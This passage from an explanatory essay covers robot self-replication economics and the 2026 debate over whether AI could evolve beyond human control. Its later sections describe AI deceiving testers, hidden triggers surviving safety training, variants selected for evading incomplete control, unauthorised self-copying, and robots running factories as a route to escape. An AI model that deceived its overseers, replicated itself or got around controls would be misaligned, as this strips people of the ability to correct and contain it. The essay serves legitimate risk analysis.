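The research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that this dependence could end. If robots did all the work of making robots, output would double in a time set by how much a robot produces and how much it costs. Suppose a robot and its share of the factory cost *K*, and together they produce goods worth *v* a year after upkeep. If the owners spend everything on more robots and factories, then

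doubling time = 0.69 × *K*/*v*.

The result depends heavily on what *K* includes. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. With those numbers in the formula, robots would double every month. This is far too fast, because the robot also needs a building, tools, materials and power, and because nobody would keep paying $30 an hour for its work once robots were common.

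Binder's own estimate avoids both mistakes by counting what the whole economy needs. It uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow when it makes all its own inputs. Binder treats workers as one more product and applies this method:

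| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Full automation, all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

Robots and chips make up only a small part of this economy. Binder finds that growth would hardly slow even if they cost ten times as much. Factories, machinery, power stations and the industries that supply them make up most of what has to double.

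Replacing all the staff who assemble humanoid robots with humanoid robots would save little labour. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories producing 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, so each worker would account for 83 to 250 robots a year. Robots would speed up growth much more if they could build the factories, run the machine tools and make the reducers.

### Materials, energy and missing tasks

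Raw materials seem the least serious obstacle. Binder notes that mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even much higher mining costs would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over, but solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace it, though at the slower pace shown in the table.

Energy is a bigger problem at the start, because power stations take a lot of equipment to build. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two years to double again. Machine tools are also scarce at first, and the whole economy takes several years to double for the first time. The one-year figure applies only once every industry has grown into the right proportion to the others.

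The estimate looks weakest on supply chains, because a table of 402 industries cannot show a shortage of one kind of gearbox. Denain and Rivière looked at such shortages directly, and asked what would happen if demand for robots suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These numbers are lower than the tens of millions that Binder expects within a few years of automation, but Denain and Rivière deliberately assume that people do nearly all the work. They also see no deep obstacle to making more reducers, which need micrometre precision but no clean rooms. In China, a new factory takes six to nine months to build if money is not a constraint.

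Another objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if machines did 19 of every 20 tasks and people did the other, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and someone may have automated the last task by then. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on workers being interchangeable. If the remaining task were repairing chip-making machines, for example, a million former shop assistants could not take it over in four years.

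All of these estimates also assume an AI that can do any work people can, including physical work. Binder expects that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and that hardware isn't holding robots back. Tesla's trouble with hands is only limited evidence against this, because the robots Binder has in mind would often be arms with simple grippers and tools. Robots' limited ability to work without help is the larger problem. The Optimus robots working in Tesla's factories still run programs for particular tasks, and no one has shown that robots could keep a factory running alone. If that changes, the case for an industrial explosion is good. A year or two per doubling seems a reasonable guess for a mature robot economy, but it is not an estimate of when that growth would begin.

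### Growth and selection

If UBTECH built 10,000 Walkers to the same design, their numbers would grow without any evolution. Small differences still occur between robots, and UBTECH is well placed to use them because it gives each robot a serial number and records its batch of parts, assembly settings and test results. If robots with one batch of joints lasted longer, engineers could find out why and change the design for every later robot. Without the engineers, the advantage would end with that batch because the design would stay the same.

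Most heritable variation is between models. XPENG went through eight generations of prototypes, some with four legs, before it began building IRON in a factory, and Tesla is already planning the successor to its current robot. Each new model keeps much of the old one, and some sell better than others. Humanoid designs therefore meet Lewontin's conditions, as Butler's steam engines did. Companies supply the variation, and buyers do the selecting. This is a breeder scenario with many breeders, none of whom controls the whole population.

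At present, selection among humanoids has little to do with useful work. Denain and Rivière observe that people buy most humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots cannot yet do much else. Investors also choose which robots to back, often before any customer buys one. XPENG's robot IRON became famous for walking so smoothly that viewers suspected a person was inside, until engineers cut open its leg on stage. The company's robotics division later raised more than $900 million without having delivered a robot to a paying customer.

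Rapid growth would change which designs spread. If reducers remained scarce, a company that found a way to use three planetary reducers per robot instead of six could build twice as many robots from the same supply, and might overtake a rival whose robots worked slightly better. Factories short of reducers would also pay well for robots that could make them. Even if buyers only wanted to fill orders faster, they could in this way favour robots that depended less and less on people for their parts.

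## The 2026 dispute over whether AI could evolve beyond human control

Companies and customers choose which humanoid robots multiply, though none of them controls the whole population. In April 2026 three scientists warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI could soon evolve without anyone making such choices. They were Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist, and Luc Steels, who founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that people still breed AI, much as they breed dogs.

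### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define their subject as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. The definition includes robots, which they call embodied AI. They contrast breeder scenarios with ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody controls the copying.

Müller and colleagues draw part of their evidence about ecosystem scenarios from simulated worlds such as Tierra, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Tierra's programs competed for memory and processor time, and nobody gave them a goal. Some evolved into parasites that saved effort by taking what they needed from neighbouring programs. Resistant hosts evolved next, then parasites of the parasites. None of these programs was intelligent. The researchers therefore think it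 may matter less when AI matches human intelligence than when it can evolve greater complexity by itself.

Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus in its press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The virus changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. This shows that a simple replicator can exploit a cleverer animal, but rabies has never displaced mammals. Cyanobacteria are a better example of a takeover, because they filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life.

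Müller and colleagues also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms. It can inherit what it has learned, improve itself by design and acquire working parts from other systems, as bacteria acquire resistance genes. But they think AI has yet to cross two thresholds, because people still maintain the systems and deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution.

To keep it that way, they propose that a person must approve any step by which an AI deploys or hosts itself. Developers would treat variants of a model as genetic material and track where merged models and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) came from. Routine tests would make deception a disadvantage. The press release goes further and calls for central human control of reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

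### Selfishness and domestication

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had started this line of argument in 2023 with the paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". Hendrycks's slides (2024) summarise it in three steps. First, evolution by natural selection produces selfish behaviour. Second, natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because developers compete. Third, future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, such as self-preservation, deception and power-seeking, because these help an agent's information to spread.

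Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which places processes along several dimensions instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. These dimensions include how faithfully offspring inherit traits, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Bacteria competing in a flask come close to the ideal case on all of them. Boudry and Friederich argue that a process becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed from above by intelligent agents, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) summarises.

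Boudry and Friederich compare this kind of process to domestication, which Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* judges by who controls reproduction. Dog breeders choose which animals mate, and they rarely breed dogs that attack people. Animals that escape and choose their own mates are feral, and house cats are somewhere in between. Companies, customers and regulators likewise want AI that is helpful and obedient, so selection should favour those traits. This is close to Samuel Butler's view that people multiply the machines that serve them well. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI reproducing without supervision could be gravely dangerous.

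### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues object that nobody controls AI centrally, and they think the situation resembles an ecosystem more than livestock breeding. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters), and later users may want different things from it than its developer did. For example, a platform may favour whatever keeps people watching, and a criminal whatever gets past a filter.

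Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is how domestication usually worked. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices and produced many different breeds. Boudry argues that a criminal who breeds a harmful AI is still a breeder, and that the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from tobacco companies' pursuit of profit.

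Boudry is right that having many selectors is different from having none, but many selectors can still produce something that none of them wanted. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their market had 20 agents, all running the same language model and differing only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, and their instructions were reworded copies of a highly profitable agent's.

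In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units. In the other, agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, regardless of accuracy. Each agent started with 1,000 units. In both markets, the average agent at first lost just over 200 units a round, fast enough to go bankrupt after about five rounds. In a third condition, the experimenters replaced agents at random.

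| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The instructions that spread in the second market included "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy collapsed there because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. The agents did not know the rules and had no memory, so none of them could have planned this.

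The experimenters controlled all the copying, so this was still a breeder scenario. Real customers would also soon stop using a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. The result is more worrying for work that customers cannot easily check, where a market that rewards low prices could spread a fault for years without any AI escaping human control.

### Breeding for intelligence

Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at escaping, but Müller and colleagues argue that AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. In his view, a drive for dominance must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

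Chess programs are a weak test of whether AI could escape human control, because they can only choose moves. An agent that can write code and use a bank account can cause trouble without any drive for dominance if it has a badly chosen task and can get around obstacles. However, greater intelligence does not necessarily bring more disobedience. Breeders can select for both ability and obedience if they can measure obedience.

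Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, doubt that people can keep AI's evolution under control. They argue that as AI grows more complex, people will have to judge it by its behaviour alone, which they call "phenotypic" evaluation, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also worked for millennia without knowing any genetics.

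But a breeder who misjudges one dog puts only a few people at risk, while a developer who misjudges an AI may run millions of copies of it. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks. Testers who run it 10,000 times have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure. If customers then give it a billion tasks, they can expect about 1,000 failures.

A good test matters even more when systems can redesign themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour changes only by selection. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also pass on what they learn. In "agent-directed" evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian the slowest. But if the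 test has the wrong target, generating more variants only makes the population reach that target sooner.

In the model, each individual chooses between two actions, and only those that choose the successful one have offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest when a share *p* of its members choose it. A lineage in which a share *f* choose it loses this much growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale:

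*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

If *p* is 0.8 but the evaluation uses 0.6, the lineage settles at *f* = 0.6 and loses about 0.09 per generation. After ten generations it is only about 40 percent as large as it could have been, even though its scores on that evaluation improve steadily.

Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct the error, because lineages nearer to 0.8 grow faster. This is reassuring only because growth is the true goal in their model. The AI systems that multiply fastest may not be the ones people want, in which case selection would add to the error.

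### Deception

Müller and colleagues also object that language models already deceive people and can keep hidden triggers despite safety training, so breeders cannot tell which models are safe. Boudry thinks this behavior is mostly imitation. A model that has learned from human writing will write like a rogue AI if someone puts it in a story about one. In biology, a moth's wing pattern counts as deception because the genes for it spread when it works. Boudry argues that a language model's future, by contrast, does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

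This may be true of a single conversation, but developers decide which models to release and build on partly by how the models behave in tests. If a model passes because it looks safer than it is, later models may inherit whatever made it look safe. This process requires no intention, as Boudry himself says of the moth.

Boudry's better argument is that laboratories retrain models that deceive, so selection works against deception. This should help a great deal, but only against deception that the laboratories detect. Suppose half of 100 candidate models are deceptive and the tests catch 90 percent of those. Of the 55 models that pass, only 5 are deceptive, but those 5 are the ones the tests are worst at catching. If developers base the next generation on these 55 models and use the same tests, the tests will catch a smaller share of the deceptive ones.

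In their reply, Müller and colleagues add that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that this leverage might help the AI gain the ability to copy itself with heritable variation.

### When control selects for resistance

Müller and colleagues expect any incomplete control on evolving AI to favour variants that get around it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, but expects an arms race without a final winner. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades and have always caught up before one infected every computer. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry admits one exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but replies that feral AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI working for people. That defence depends on the well-behaved AI being capable enough and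 actually well behaved.

The effect of incomplete control depends on how early it starts. Suppose one copy in a million is initially a resistant variant, and no new variants arise. Each clean-up deletes 99 percent of ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones, and the survivors double in number before the next clean-up.

| Copies at the start | Ordinary copies after four clean-ups | Resistant copies after four clean-ups |
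|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | about 160 | about 1,000 |
| 10,000 | almost certainly none | almost certainly none |

In the larger population, nearly all the survivors are resistant, as Müller and colleagues would predict. The smaller population probably started with no resistant copies, so the same imperfect method wipes it out. This is a good reason to act early, but it also suggests that control can be useful without being "absolute and complete".

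### How near the danger is

All of them agree that people should not release self-replicating AI agents into the wild, but they disagree about how close anyone is to doing so. Müller and colleagues thought that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code, were moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replied that people still choose the tests that decide which agents reproduce, which is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

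In their PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". In a July commentary in the same journal, Boudry called the danger overstated. He argued that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that people knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before 2020 and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

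Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI programs copied themselves, sometimes without authorisation. They acknowledge that the copying is not yet a result of evolution, but say it makes the move to an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry's historical comparison is less reassuring for an AI that already has these abilities from training, because it would not need millions of years of evolution in the wild to acquire them. But a program that spreads quickly by making exact copies of itself is still not evolving.

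Their remaining argument is that when some experts fear the collapse of society, nobody should wait for certainty before acting. Boudry replies that such precaution can also cause deaths. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels, and for the suspension of a COVID-19 vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. These examples are a good reason to weigh the harms of acting against the harms of waiting, but they are a weak argument against banning the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry supports that ban anyway, and it would sacrifice few benefits.

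Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeding and ecosystems without a way to tell when a system has crossed from one to the other. They would assess five properties:

- whether the system can start new copies of itself
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later copies
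- whether it has ways of varying them
- what rewards or pressures select among the variants
- what it can reach, such as cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures

They would also require developers to record the descent of everything a system can inherit, and forbid AI to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. This is more practical than arguing over whether AI has gone feral, because a system can have some of these properties and lack others. But their "thresholds" are prohibitions and required safeguards, such as shutdown tests, and include no figures. One measurable quantity would be the average number of working copies that each copy makes without human help. The line grows if that average is above one and dies out if it is below one, as von Neumann's automaton would with too many copying errors.

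### What changes with robots

The arguments about testing and markets apply to robots with little change. Buyers who want a cheap robot may get one that is also careless around people, just as the market for short answers produced wrong ones. Eiben and colleagues had already concluded that evolving robots could do harm with no more than animal intelligence. Szathmáry's institute warns in its press release that an efficient replicator will eventually take resources people need. This argument is stronger for robots, which would use metal and land as well as electricity.

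Robots would escape human control much more slowly than software, and the escape would be easier to notice, because robots need bodies. Growing from 10 copies to about 10,000 takes ten doublings, which is ten hours for a program that doubles every hour and ten years for robots that double every year. People could use that time to find the factory, cut off its power or withhold its chips and gearboxes. The robot population would also stay small for longer, and imperfect control works best on small populations.

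This protection does not cover a robot's software. A control program that spread from robot to robot would need no factory, because people would already have built the robots. It would be more like a virus, and it could have no more copies than there were robots able to run it. Owners could stop it by switching off those robots or reinstalling their software, as long as they noticed the program and still controlled the switches.

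The protection also weakens if robots run the factories. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs (2026)* notes that people will, at least initially, decide which AI systems get computing resources, and therefore which lineages grow. If AI systems allocated factory time, the equivalent resource for robots, the machines under selection would also control the copying. People might still be able to close the factories, but this becomes harder the more they depend on what the machines produce, as Butler saw with steam engines.

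*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers cannot become successors to humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help, and keep getting better at it. An AI that escaped onto the internet today would still depend on people to make its chips and repair its data centres. If robots ran the chip plants, power stations and mines, software could survive without people, and robots would matter to the evolution of AI mainly because they maintained its hardware. No factory is close to this, since even the newest humanoid-robot plants buy their chips and employ people.

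### Humans and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that humans and AI might evolve together instead of becoming rivals. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) compares their idea to the origin of complex cells, which began when two kinds of microbe merged. Humans would supply reproduction and energy, while AI would handle information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions, and in AI's influence on whom they meet and what work they find.

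Even with dependence, the pair would be an evolutionary individual only if it had offspring that resembled it, which is why businesses ordinarily do not qualify. Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers how this could change if parents passed copies of their AI devices to their children. A device would then leave more copies of itself if it helped a family raise more children, and fewer if it harmed the family, so selection could act on the person and the device together.

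Most people now use AI that they share with millions of strangers, and they get the next version from a company rather than a parent. Such an AI can spread even if its users have fewer children. Even if families passed AI devices down to their children, selection among families would be slow. If companies released a new version every six months, an AI could change more than 50 times in one human generation, so the companies' choices would probably affect how it changes much more than the families' choices would.

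Hochberg does not consider such a merger necessarily threatening, because many of life's major transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms. But the parts that merge may lose a great deal, even if the whole is stable. The microbes that became mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, have survived for over a billion years, but they lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own.
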